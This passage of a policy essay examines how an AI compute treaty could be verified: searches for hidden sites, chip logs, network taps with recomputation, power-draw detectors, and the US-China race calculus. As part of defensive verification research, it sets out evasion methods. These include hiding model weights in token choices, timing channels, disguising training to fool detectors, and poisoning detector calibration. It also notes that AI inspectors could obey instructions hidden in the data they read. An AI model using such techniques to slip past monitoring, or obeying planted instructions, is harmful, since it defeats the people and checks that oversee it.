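All of this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is trying to, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents with full confidence. They think that concealing 100,000 would be difficult, but they stress that their estimates for deliberate concealment are very uncertain. A hidden site at the upper end of that range could repeat a training run as large as Grok 4's in under five months.

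The AI Futures Project reached a similar range using a different method. It estimated that a Chinese effort begun a year before an agreement could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence, even if the United States carried out the project's policies competently. That share of the 20 million chips in Epoch's count would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 chips. The project's staff disagreed about the modelling and say they remain substantially uncertain.

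*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) describes the same work more optimistically, as a plan to locate 98.5% of existing chips. It reports the project's calculation that a cheating state would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from the remaining 1.5%. This calculation is reassuring only under the proposed agreement, which would also hold back progress in algorithms. Without that restraint, the unlocated chips would become more useful every year. Alexander accepts that such an agreement becomes impossible once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous model.

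A failed search is worth something, but how much depends on what the searcher could have found. If *h* is the chance, before the search, that a hidden site exists, and *d* is the chance that the search would find it, then the chance that one exists after the search has found nothing is

h(1 − d) ÷ [h(1 − d) + (1 − h)]

Suppose an American agency initially puts the chance of a hidden site at 20%. If it would find a site of 50,000 chips 80% of the time, an empty search cuts its estimate to about 5%. If it would find a site of 1,000 chips only 10% of the time, an empty search cuts the estimate only to 18%. Officials who say "we have seen no evidence of a secret programme" should specify what size of programme they mean.

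### Spies and insiders

Intelligence services can improve those odds. They have better satellites than the public, intercept communications and recruit informants. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building a secret uranium enrichment plant near Qom, which their intelligence services had been watching. That is encouraging, but it is hard to know by how much intelligence services improve the odds, because the public mostly hears about the secret sites they found.

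*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, argues that human sources will become more important as AI makes technical collection cheap and floods the world with noise and disinformation. The CIA has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it seems right for data centres, because someone inside can report what the chips are being used for, which a photograph can't show.

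Large projects are also harder to keep secret. If each person has a 1% chance of talking in a given year, a project with 20 people has an 18% chance of leaking that year, and one with 200 people has an 87% chance. These figures assume that people decide independently, so they overstate the chance of a leak in a state that punishes leaks, where everyone fears the same punishment and may keep silent. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private developers and weak against states.

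### Training spread over many sites

So far we have assumed that the hidden chips are in one building. In ordinary training, chips have to be close together because they exchange updates after every step. Training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 this way over a typical home internet connection would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

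Newer methods reduce the traffic between sites by having each one train its own copy of the model alone for many steps. The sites then combine their changes and continue training from the result. In the experiments that introduced one such method, DiLoCo, sites could go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes large companies that link several big clusters from communities that pool computers over the internet. Linking big clusters hardly affects detection. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a ten-gigawatt training run divided among a dozen sites. Each site would draw about 800 megawatts, 80 times the level at which satellite detection becomes reliable.

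Small sites are the main worry, but the results of training across them have been modest so far. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published run using the DiLoCo approach, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4 and half the strictest limit in any draft treaty. The model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023.

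The compute used in runs of this kind has been growing about 20-fold a year. If that growth continued from Covenant-72B, a run would pass 10^25 FLOP in the spring of 2027 and 10^26 around the end of that year. Epoch thinks the engineering is feasible but doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips to catch up with the frontier this decade. That doubt doesn't apply to a government or a large company, which may already own enough chips.

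The better reason for calm is that splitting a run wastes computing power. Epoch notes that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If the same loss recurs with every further eightfold increase, a run over *n* sites needs

1.5^(log₈ n)

times as much compute as a run in one place. That is about 2.5 times for 100 sites and six times for 10,000. A run of 10^26 on 10,000 H100s would then take almost two years if the chips were spread over 100 sites, instead of 290 days in one building.

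Rahman's simulation, which also accounts for slow connections, estimates that a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about three times as much. It suggests that a determined developer could exceed every compute limit now in law or under discussion using only small sites, though the cost rises steeply for the largest runs. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours very strict limits, but openly acknowledges the simulation's weaknesses. The simulation extrapolates from experiments on models of at most 16 billion parameters with at most 16 copies, and its figures above 10^26 are very uncertain.

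No leading company would accept a threefold cost while it can lawfully build a large data centre. A ban would change that, so the present lack of large distributed runs is weak evidence of what would happen under one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a broader sceptical argument by Mueller that AI computing is "just distributed computing", and that governing it would take an unrealistic degree of control over computers in general. The paper itself warns that outsiders could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade. If the limit is 10^24 or 10^25, they may lose the ability to detect violations sooner. At 10^27 a hidden developer would still need so many chips that their purchase would be very hard to miss, which is partly why Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips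 than hunt for secret data centres.

### Searching for small sites at home

A government has a much better chance of finding small sites on its own territory, because it can get the electricity records. Parshall looks at clusters of 16 H100s, the largest that the strictest draft treaty would leave unregistered. With cooling, such a cluster draws about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American homes. A cluster on its own meter would stand out because few buildings draw power so steadily. A typical business's average load is about half its peak, and of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six usually stayed above 90% of their peak.

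Utilities already find loads this small. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year at about 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts. The power company, BC Hydro, compared the electricity entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters, and looked for growers where the two didn't match. It cut the theft by more than 80%. Sacramento's utility gave the police lists of customers who averaged over 3.8 kilowatts, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued over it. A search for AI chips would face the same objection, though American law gives businesses less protection from such searches than it gives homes.

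Some clusters would not appear in the records, so Parshall proposes random inspections to find them. If *k* clusters are hidden among *N* possible sites, inspectors need about 3*N*/*k* visits for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A run of 10^26 FLOP over two years would take about 130 clusters, and Parshall counts roughly 235,000 American sites that could hold one. Inspectors would therefore need about 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year.

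| Size of the hidden run | Clusters needed | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 13 | about 24,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 130 | about 2,700 |
| 10^27 FLOP | about 1,300 | about 270 |

The American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so even the number of visits in the first row is feasible, though only just. That number rises to 40,000 on less favourable assumptions about where the clusters are. All of these figures hold only if inspectors always find the chips when they visit the right site. If they missed the chips half the time, they would need twice as many visits.

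Hurrying would not help the developer much. Finishing in one year instead of two takes twice as many clusters, which halves the total number of visits needed, so the number needed per year stays the same. A larger network also needs more people, any of whom could report a cluster. Parshall expects each cluster to need a technician about once a year, in addition to the electricians and building staff who might wonder what it is.

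These methods work only if the inspectors can trust the meters. Beijing could use the methods against a Chinese company that broke Chinese rules. But if the Chinese state ran the clusters itself, it would also control the utility, the meters and the inspectors. Washington would then have to rely on its spies, because satellites can't pick out sites this small.

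## Checking what a declared data centre is running

When a company declares a data centre, inspectors know where its chips are but not what the chips are doing. Suppose a Chinese company has declared a site with 100,000 H100s, under an agreement that lets it answer customers' questions there but not train large models. American inspectors won't take the company's word that it is complying, and the company won't let them read its model weights, code or customers' messages, since any of these would be worth stealing. An American company would be just as wary of Chinese inspectors. The inspectors therefore have to establish that the chips did only permitted work while learning almost nothing else about that work.

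*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the inspectors' job into confirming that the company did the work it declared, that this work complied with the rules, and that the chips did nothing else. Most of the difficulty is in the last part.

### Keeping a log on the chip

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early design that most later ones build on. A chip taking part in training holds part of the model's weights in its memory. At random moments, on average once every ten days, the chip's built-in software would copy those weights and store a hash of them, which is a short fingerprint computed from the data. The same data always gives the same hash, but it is practically impossible to recover the data from the hash or to find other data with the same hash. An inspector can therefore keep the hash without learning the weights, and the company can't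 later pretend that the chip held something else.

The company also keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and regular checkpoints. When an inspector reads a hash from a chip, the company has to produce the transcript of the run it came from. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so the inspector picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, and a cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connections, repeats only the training between them. If each result is close to the recorded checkpoint, the transcript is probably genuine. Programs on the same cluster can then check the transcript against the rules without showing anyone the data.

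Inspectors don't need to visit every chip, only enough to catch one from any large run. If a run uses *c* of the world's *C* chips, each chip stores *r* hashes a day and the inspection period lasts *D* days, the number of chips to check for a probability *p* of catching the run is

s = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (c/C)(1 − e^(−rD)))

Shavit estimates how many checks would be needed in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a training run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days, with a probability of 90%, would take about 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector made 1,000 checks a year, this would require about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would require about ten times as many.

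The design needs a chip whose log the owner can't tamper with and a cluster that both sides trust, and neither exists yet. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that current commercial chips have no trustworthy way of monitoring their own use. Scher and Thiergart call a cluster that both sides trust "a tall order". Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope, so neither Washington nor Beijing could be confident in a chip that the other had supplied.

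### Recording the traffic instead

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tries to do without both. His system would fit existing data centres and would need no chip that both sides trust. It works in five steps:

1. The company declares what its machines did, for example that a certain block of traffic was a named model's answer to a customer. This commits it to a claim that inspectors can test.
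2. Devices called network taps, on the cables between the machines and the outside world, hash everything that passes. The company keeps the data and the inspectors get only the hashes. If the company alters a record afterwards, the record no longer matches its hash.
3. The inspectors choose hashes at random, after the work is over, so the company can't behave well only when someone is looking.
4. The company feeds the data behind the chosen hashes into a small sealed-off group of computers in its own building. One computer belongs to the company, one to the inspectors and one to a third party. Each checks the data against the hashes, then reruns the declared model on the declared input.
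5. The computers compare their results with the recorded output and with one another. Only if they agree does a short verdict leave the room.

The inspectors' equipment handles secret data in steps 2 and 4, so the company needs to know that the equipment isn't leaking any. An optical splitter, which is little more than two glass fibres fused together, gives the company a copy of everything the equipment sends out. The company can recompute the hashes and confirm that the signal contains nothing else. It also receives and retransmits the signal on its own equipment, which removes any message hidden in the timing or the light itself. Another splitter lets the inspectors confirm that the company changed nothing. Both sides must trust the splitters, but they can examine the glass under a microscope.

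Inspectors can use a similar method to do the rerun on ordinary AI chips. Their computer gives the chip the input but not the answer the company claimed, so even a sabotaged chip can't fake a match.

A failed check can mean different things. If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the company has failed outright. If the rerun gives a different output, the company may have lied about the model, or someone may have recorded a setting wrongly. Cankaya leaves the follow-up investigation to the negotiators, but the two sides would have to agree on it in advance, because an inspector who treats every glitch as a violation will soon wreck the agreement.

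The taps themselves would cost little compared with the data centre. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, also by Cankaya, estimates that taps at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01% of the site's cost, and taps on its internal cables 0.2% to 1.5%. For a $5 billion site, that is under $500,000 at the edge and $10 million to $75 million inside. Internal cables carry so much data that taps there could probably record only random samples. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

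### How many checks are enough

The earlier formula for spot checks on chips, 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, also works for records. It gives the chance of catching at least one false record when a share *f* of the records is false and inspectors check *n* of them at random. If 1% are false, 300 checks again give a 95% chance of catching at least one, whether there are a million records or a trillion.

The next table applies this to the site with 100,000 H100s. The site was busy all year, and the company trained a forbidden model there and recorded the work as customer service.

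| Size of the forbidden run | Share of the year's work | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 7.8% | about 40 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.8% | about 380 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.08% | about 3,800 |

These are small numbers for an automated system. Even a much lower chance of discovery could deter a government that wants to cheat secretly, because it would have to escape every audit.

The calculation assumes that a check always exposes a false record and that the forbidden work is somewhere in the records. If the work was left out of the records, checking more of them won't find it.

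### Work that never enters the records

If customers use only half of a data centre's chips, the company could secretly train a model on the rest. Its records of work for customers would all be true, so an inspector could check every one without detecting the training.

Taps make this harder, because the company has to get the results out of the building. It could try to bypass the taps with a radio, a signal on the power line or an employee smuggling out a hard drive. Cankaya's system therefore depends on guards, sensors and inspections of the cabling, much as a military facility does.

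The company could also hide the results inside permitted traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway designed to leave few places to hide anything, by overwriting the unused parts of each message and sending messages on a fixed schedule. The main exception is the model's answers. A model chooses partly at random between plausible words, and a company could make those choices spell out a secret message. If the rerun tolerates small differences, about 0.1 bits per token could still get through. On 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, at one byte per parameter, would take about six and a half days.

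An exact rerun would nearly close that channel. The company could still fake hardware failures and send a message through their timing, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would carry about 1,000 bits a day, or 125 characters. That is too little to steal a model but enough to report which of ten secret experiments worked. Because even a short result from AI research can be very valuable, inspectors also need to know how much computing the chips did in total.

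A power meter is the obvious instrument for this check, but a company can do its declared work in an unusually energy-efficient way and use the saved energy for something else. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that the energy needed for one operation on Nvidia's older A100 chips varied about 25-fold with the format and values of the numbers.

| What the inspectors know | Hidden work they can't rule out, as a share of the chip's capacity |
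|---|---|
| Power use and the declared number format | 116% |
| The above, plus the energy used when they rerun the declared work | 34% |
| The above, assuming the hidden work resembles a real AI model | 7.1% |
| The above, with tighter limits on the chip's idle power | 5.9% |

The first figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. These figures are worst cases; in an attack that Kimpson and colleagues ran, they hid work worth up to 41% of the chip's capacity. But all the figures below the first also depend on inspectors knowing the chip's clock speed, and no reliable way of observing it from outside is ready for use. If inspectors don't know the clock speed, rerunning the work barely helps and the limit on hidden work stays near 100%.

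Even 5.9% is a lot on a large site. If the result carried over to 100,000 H100s, the hidden share would equal 5,900 chips running at full capacity, which could pass 10^25 FLOP in about three weeks. Power meters are useful support for recomputation, but they are far too imprecise to replace it.

Inspectors could also deny a hidden program the memory it needs to run. They could have the company fill all the spare memory on a group of machines with random data and then demand pieces of it at short notice. A machine that had kept a secret model in that space couldn't answer in time. Cankaya expects the process to take tens of minutes for the main memory and hours for the disks, so it would suit occasional surprise checks.

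### Reruns that give a different answer

Recomputation is a poor test if an honest rerun can give a different result. AI chips round their numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, a calculator that keeps only three significant digits gets 1,000 when it adds 4 to 1,000, and still gets 1,000 when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. In a language model, a rounding difference like this can change a word of the output, and then everything after that word.

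This problem looks largely solved for models that are answering questions. Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that the apparent randomness comes from rounding that a program can predict. Inspectors can reproduce an output exactly if the company records the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, how it divided the work between chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and it is a single number. Inspectors don't need the same type of chip, because software can imitate its rounding. Cankaya demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small model, with a program not optimised for speed.

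Training is harder to check because small differences accumulate over thousands of steps. Shavit's design therefore accepts a result that is only close, and a cheat can exploit that tolerance. Researchers have fooled an early version of the method with fake transcripts, and a state might be willing to spend more on forging a transcript than it spent on training. Shavit suggests making the company commit to its data and settings before the run starts, when it can't know which moments the chips will log. That rules out many forgeries, but it doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own training data during the run.

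Cryptography might one day make the rerun unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that a certain model produced a certain output without revealing the model. Cankaya treats this as a fallback because it is slow. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Even so, he estimates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could prove enough randomly sampled requests each day to rule out, with 95% confidence, that more than 0.028% of all requests were false. But the proofs use whole numbers and can't yet reproduce a chip's rounding.

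### Telling training from ordinary use

Some proposed agreements would limit training but leave companies free to use their existing models. Inspectors could then skip most of the recomputation if they could recognise training from the outside. Training repeats a regular cycle of calculation and weight updates, which shows in the current a chip draws.

Checking what a declared data centre is running works very well when the company isn't hiding anything. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98% accuracy using readings from the chips' own sensors. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports 97% accuracy on types of model that were new to its program, using a probe clamped to a chip's power cable.

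Both teams also tried to fool their own detectors. The best disguise was to update only a small add-on to the model and to spread the updates thinly among ordinary answers. Detection fell to 43% with the chips' sensors and to between 48% and 88% with the probe. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection back to at least 98% with a second test that looks for each individual update. A company using the disguise would also train its model more slowly.

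In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a detector only on the declared work. It raises an alarm at anything else, so nobody has to guess in advance how a company might cheat. On one H200 chip, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary answers, with a typical delay of three seconds. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second stretches in every type of disguise he tried, but he didn't try the thinly spread updates that the other detectors had missed.

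The detector's weak point is the recording it learns from. Kimpson used 340 five-second stretches of permitted work to set the alarm threshold. When he mixed in 18 stretches of training (90 seconds), the detector missed one of the disguised runs completely and still raised no alarm on permitted work. It also still caught undisguised training, so testing it with that would not have exposed the fault. Inspectors would have to watch the company make the recording and then test the detector with training that is hard to spot.

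False alarms are another problem at scale. Kimpson's detector raised one in 8.8 hours of declared work, which is excellent for a single chip, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could ignore most of them, since a large training run should trigger alarms on thousands of chips at once, but nobody has tested this on more than one chip. Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters, and the site offered one kind of service. A real company runs many models under changing loads and would have to record them all.

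Reinforcement learning is the hardest case because much of it consists of the model attempting tasks, which uses the same calculations as answering customers. Only the weight updates are distinctive, and the company could produce the attempts at the declared site and send them to a small hidden one for the updates. Kimpson and Gargiulo and Kulp count a stretch of activity as training only if it contains a complete update. Under that definition, even a perfect detector would find no training at the declared site.

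Recomputation has a better chance here because it reveals the requests and which model processed them. A million attempts at the same 10,000 programming problems don't look like customer traffic. The company would also have to keep loading new versions of the model, which would break a rule that only approved models may run. Cankaya gives such a rule as an example, and it would cover models a company uses only internally. But judging the purpose of a request takes interpretation. Cankaya would have AI inspectors do this inside the sealed room, and they could make mistakes or follow instructions hidden in the text they read.

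### Combining the methods

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. Each layer could verify compliance alone if fully developed, but the technical ones could be evaded until they had much more research and testing.

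The layers are useful together because they tend to fail in different ways. Taps miss work that sends nothing out of the building, but that work still uses power. A power meter can't distinguish a new model from an old one, but recomputation can. An electrician may know about a cable that bypasses the taps. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are, but this matters less if the sensors work. If six layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and failed independently, together they would catch it 98% of the time. In practice, their failures would overlap. For instance, the taps and the sensors depend on the same guards, so a state that corrupted the guards could defeat both.

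Two simpler methods deserve a place beside the technical ones. Inspectors could live at the site, or the company could switch its chips off.

| Method | Readiness | Cost | Intrusion | What both sides have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging inside chips | Years away for secure versions | Possible replacement of older chips | High, since software reads the chip's memory | The chip's designer and factory |
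| Taps and recomputation | Parts exist, but no complete system | Under 10% of the monitored hardware, as a target | Moderate, since only hashes and verdicts leave | Optical parts and physical security |
| Power and current sensors | Tested on single chips | Probably low | Low | The sensor and the recording of permitted work |
| Resident inspectors | Available now | Mostly salaries | High, since people may see secrets | The inspectors' discretion and the guards |
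| Switching chips off | Available now | The loss of everything the chips would have done | Very low | Seals and a meter |

Resident inspectors can count chips, follow cables and question engineers, but they can't tell what a chip is calculating by looking at it. They may be most useful for protecting the taps and sensors. Switching chips off is the most reliable method, because a disconnected chip computes nothing and an inspector can confirm that it is disconnected without seeing any secrets. But at $30,000 per chip, this would leave $3 billion of hardware idle at the example site. The seals would also have to report continuously, since 100,000 H100s could pass 10^25 FLOP within three days of being switched back on.

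Researchers disagree about how much precision an agreement needs. Cankaya wants evidence that identifies every calculation a model performs, because inspectors could then check almost any rule. A reader replying to *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* on LessWrong argues that a first system only has to give a warning, and would build it around detectors that recognise types of work. Such a system could be ready sooner, because a probe on a power cable is much simpler than a sealed room with three rival computers. But the detectors are weakest on reinforcement learning, so an agreement that relied on them for long would be easy to evade.

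### Prototypes and time to deploy

Nobody has yet run the whole system in a working data centre. Cankaya and colleagues have only designed and simulated their gateway, and the simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, about 2,500 times slower than a typical cable at the edge of a data centre. They point out that the parts already work at full speed elsewhere. Germany's stock exchange, for example, uses 60 tapping devices to record and time its traffic.

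Two pilots are under way, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a paper by the engineering firm Amodo. Amodo is building a recomputation system with network taps on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is fitting monitoring equipment to H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team will try to defeat it and publish the results, including the failures. The second pilot should be more informative, because almost all results so far come from researchers attacking their own designs.

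Estimates of the time needed depend on what they cover. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration gateway in a few months. Tapping the copper cables that connect chips within a rack would need at least a year of work before manufacturing could start. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that checking data centres could be possible "within a few years" if governments made a serious effort. Cankaya says a system should take weeks or months to deploy, but he means this as a requirement for designers, not a forecast. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a plain-language guide to his proposal, repeats his warning that many pieces still need extensive work.

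Taps and recomputation could plausibly be ready at large sites in a year or two with government money. Anything built into chips would probably take longer. If Washington and Beijing reached an agreement next month, they would have to start with resident inspectors, staff interviews and switched-off chips, and add the taps later.

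## Pressure on a rival that has agreed to nothing

Many people object to limits on American AI development because Chinese developers would carry on. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) raised this objection within a week of Amodei's September essay. Amodei partly agrees with it. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he argues that democracies can slow down by no more than the size of their lead, or Chinese projects could pull ahead.

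### When racing is the best reply

Game theorists study this kind of choice with a payoff table. Suppose the United States and China can each either restrain their developers or race. If only one country races, it gains an advantage worth 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, neither gains an advantage. Racing also risks a disaster, such as losing control of a powerful AI system, in which each country would lose 100. The chance of disaster is 5% if one country races and 8% if both do. Each cell below shows the average result for the United States, followed by the average result for China.

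| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 0, 0 | −15, 5 |
| United States races | 5, −15 | −8, −8 |

With these numbers, the United States does better by racing, whatever China does. It gets 5 instead of 0 if China restrains itself, and −8 instead of −15 if China races. China faces the same choice, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries race and get −8, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both restrained themselves.

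The result depends on the advantage A, the harm from a disaster D, and the probability of disaster if one country races (p₁) or both do (p₂). A country does better by racing against a restrained rival if A > p₁ × D, and against a racing rival if A > (p₂ − p₁) × D. The next table keeps A at 10 and D at 100 and changes only the probabilities.

| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing |
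|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | Race | Race |
| 15% | 20% | Restrain | Race |
| 20% | 35% | Restrain | Restrain |

In the middle row, each country wants to do whatever the other does, so good verification might be enough to keep both restrained. In the top row, each country would be tempted to cheat even if it knew the other was complying, so an agreement would also need penalties.

The case for racing therefore assumes that the advantage is large compared with the added risk. Bauschard doubts that the advantage is large. He asks what a country would lead in, by how much and for how long, and points out that drones also need minerals, factories and trained soldiers. He also accuses Amodei of warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese state. This is a little unfair, because the passage he quotes from Amodei also mentions the risk of Chinese projects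 losing control.

The table also assumes that the losing country does nothing to stop its rival from winning. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* asks American readers to imagine that China is ahead, and argues that pushing to win would be a major blunder even if American superintelligence were certain to stay under control. If a country about to lose might attack, the advantage of winning is much smaller than it looks.

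Finally, real governments can change pace every few months in response to a rival's actions, rather than choosing once. This makes restraint less risky, as long as they can see the rival's progress and a lead of a few months isn't decisive.

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose that the leader is L months ahead, both countries have been progressing at the same pace, and the leader slows to a fraction *s* of that pace. If the follower doesn't slow down, it draws level after

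L ÷ (1 − s) months

If the leader halves its pace, a seven-month lead lasts 14 months. Epoch's observed range of four to 14 months gives eight to 28.

In those 14 months the leader makes seven months' worth of progress, so it gains seven months for safety work. If it stopped completely, the follower would catch up in seven months, and the leader would again have gained seven. As Amodei points out, however sharply the leader slows, it can delay only by the length of its lead before losing first place.

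Most safety rules would slow development far less than a long pause would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1% to 2%. If that means development would be 2% slower, a seven-month lead would last 29 years. The race argument is therefore a weak objection to testing and audits, though it remains a serious objection to a long pause.

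The formula wrongly assumes that the follower's pace doesn't depend on the leader's. Chinese developers learn from American models and papers. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that it is better to ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They separate what China achieves with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research.

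A simple model shows how much this matters. Let the follower's pace be

h + c × G

where *h* is the pace it could manage alone, as a share of the leader's former pace, G is the gap in months, and *c* measures how much it gains by copying. A wider gap leaves more to copy, which could explain why China has neither caught up nor fallen far behind. If the gap has settled at seven months and the leader then halves its pace, the follower draws level after

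7 ÷ (1 − h) × ln(0.5 ÷ (h − 0.5)) months

as long as *h* is between 50% and 100%.

| Pace the follower could manage alone | When it draws level |
|---|---|
| Nearly 100% | 14 months |
| 80% | 18 months |
| 60% | 28 months |
| 50% or less | Never, though the gap shrinks |

At 40%, for example, the gap would settle at about five weeks.

Nobody has measured *h*, but computing power gives a rough indication. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, the paper estimates that the American company's research is only about 1.9 times as fast. The Chinese company alone would then manage about 53% of the American pace, and would need more than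 42 months to catch up with a leader that had slowed to half speed. That figure is fragile, since it falls to 28 months if the true share is 60%.

Parrack concludes that the United States can slow down without losing its lead. By his figures, an American company could devote twice its Chinese counterpart's computing power to research, still move about 1.4 times as fast, and have more than 40% of its own computing power left for safety and security. He adds that a steadier pace might cause no overall delay, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. His argument is weaker if China pools its chips in one project or if the export controls fail.

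In the model, denying China chips lowers *h*, and blocking distillation and theft lowers *c*. If *c* halved and nothing else changed, a settled gap of seven months would eventually grow to 14.

### Denying China chips

Chinese executives have said openly that they are short of chips. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in July 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang also said the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. In May 2025 a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business called the shortage of chips and computing resources the "most severe problem".

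These statements are fairly good evidence, because the executives contradicted the official Chinese line that the controls are futile. But they predate January 2026, when the United States began considering licences for better chips.

Data on models' capabilities are harder to interpret. The gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch's index fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, then widened to about nine by November 2025, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the Washington think tank SCSP. Kimi K3 later came within five points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The United States has restricted chip exports since October 2022, so the controls didn't stop China from catching up, though they may have slowed it. Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's H800, a slightly weakened H100, for the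 first year, and nobody can observe how well they would have done with unlimited chips.

Scarce computing power may also have made Chinese developers more efficient. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports Bloomberg Intelligence's view that they take a leaner approach and may give up some performance. Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028* argues that efficient methods don't replace computing power, because developers need computing power for the many experiments it takes to discover them. Both could be right, since scarcity could push developers towards better methods and also limit how many they can find.

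The main argument against chip denial is that it speeds up China's own chip industry. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay from mid-2025, reports that even Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had more or less conceded this. Allen agrees that American controls made Chinese leaders much keener on self-reliance. He gives the example of the memory maker YMTC, which began working with its suppliers in 2019 to remove American technology, before any significant controls applied to the company. The effort occupied more than 800 people full time. But he argues that a stronger desire for domestic chips doesn't guarantee faster progress. China came to dominate solar cells without any American export controls, and has struggled most with the most complex chipmaking equipment.

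Production figures support Allen for now. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also quotes an unnamed executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's efforts to make its own. The critics may prove right over ten years. The Cairo Review notes that some supporters of the controls expect them to take a decade to give American developers a clear advantage, by which time China's industry may have caught up. If dangerous capabilities are likely within two or three years, China's immediate shortage of computing power matters more.

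By May 2025 China had retaliated against chip denial with bans on exports of critical minerals and rare earths. The Cairo Review puts the cost of the disruption to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not explain how it reached this figure.

### Stopping distillation

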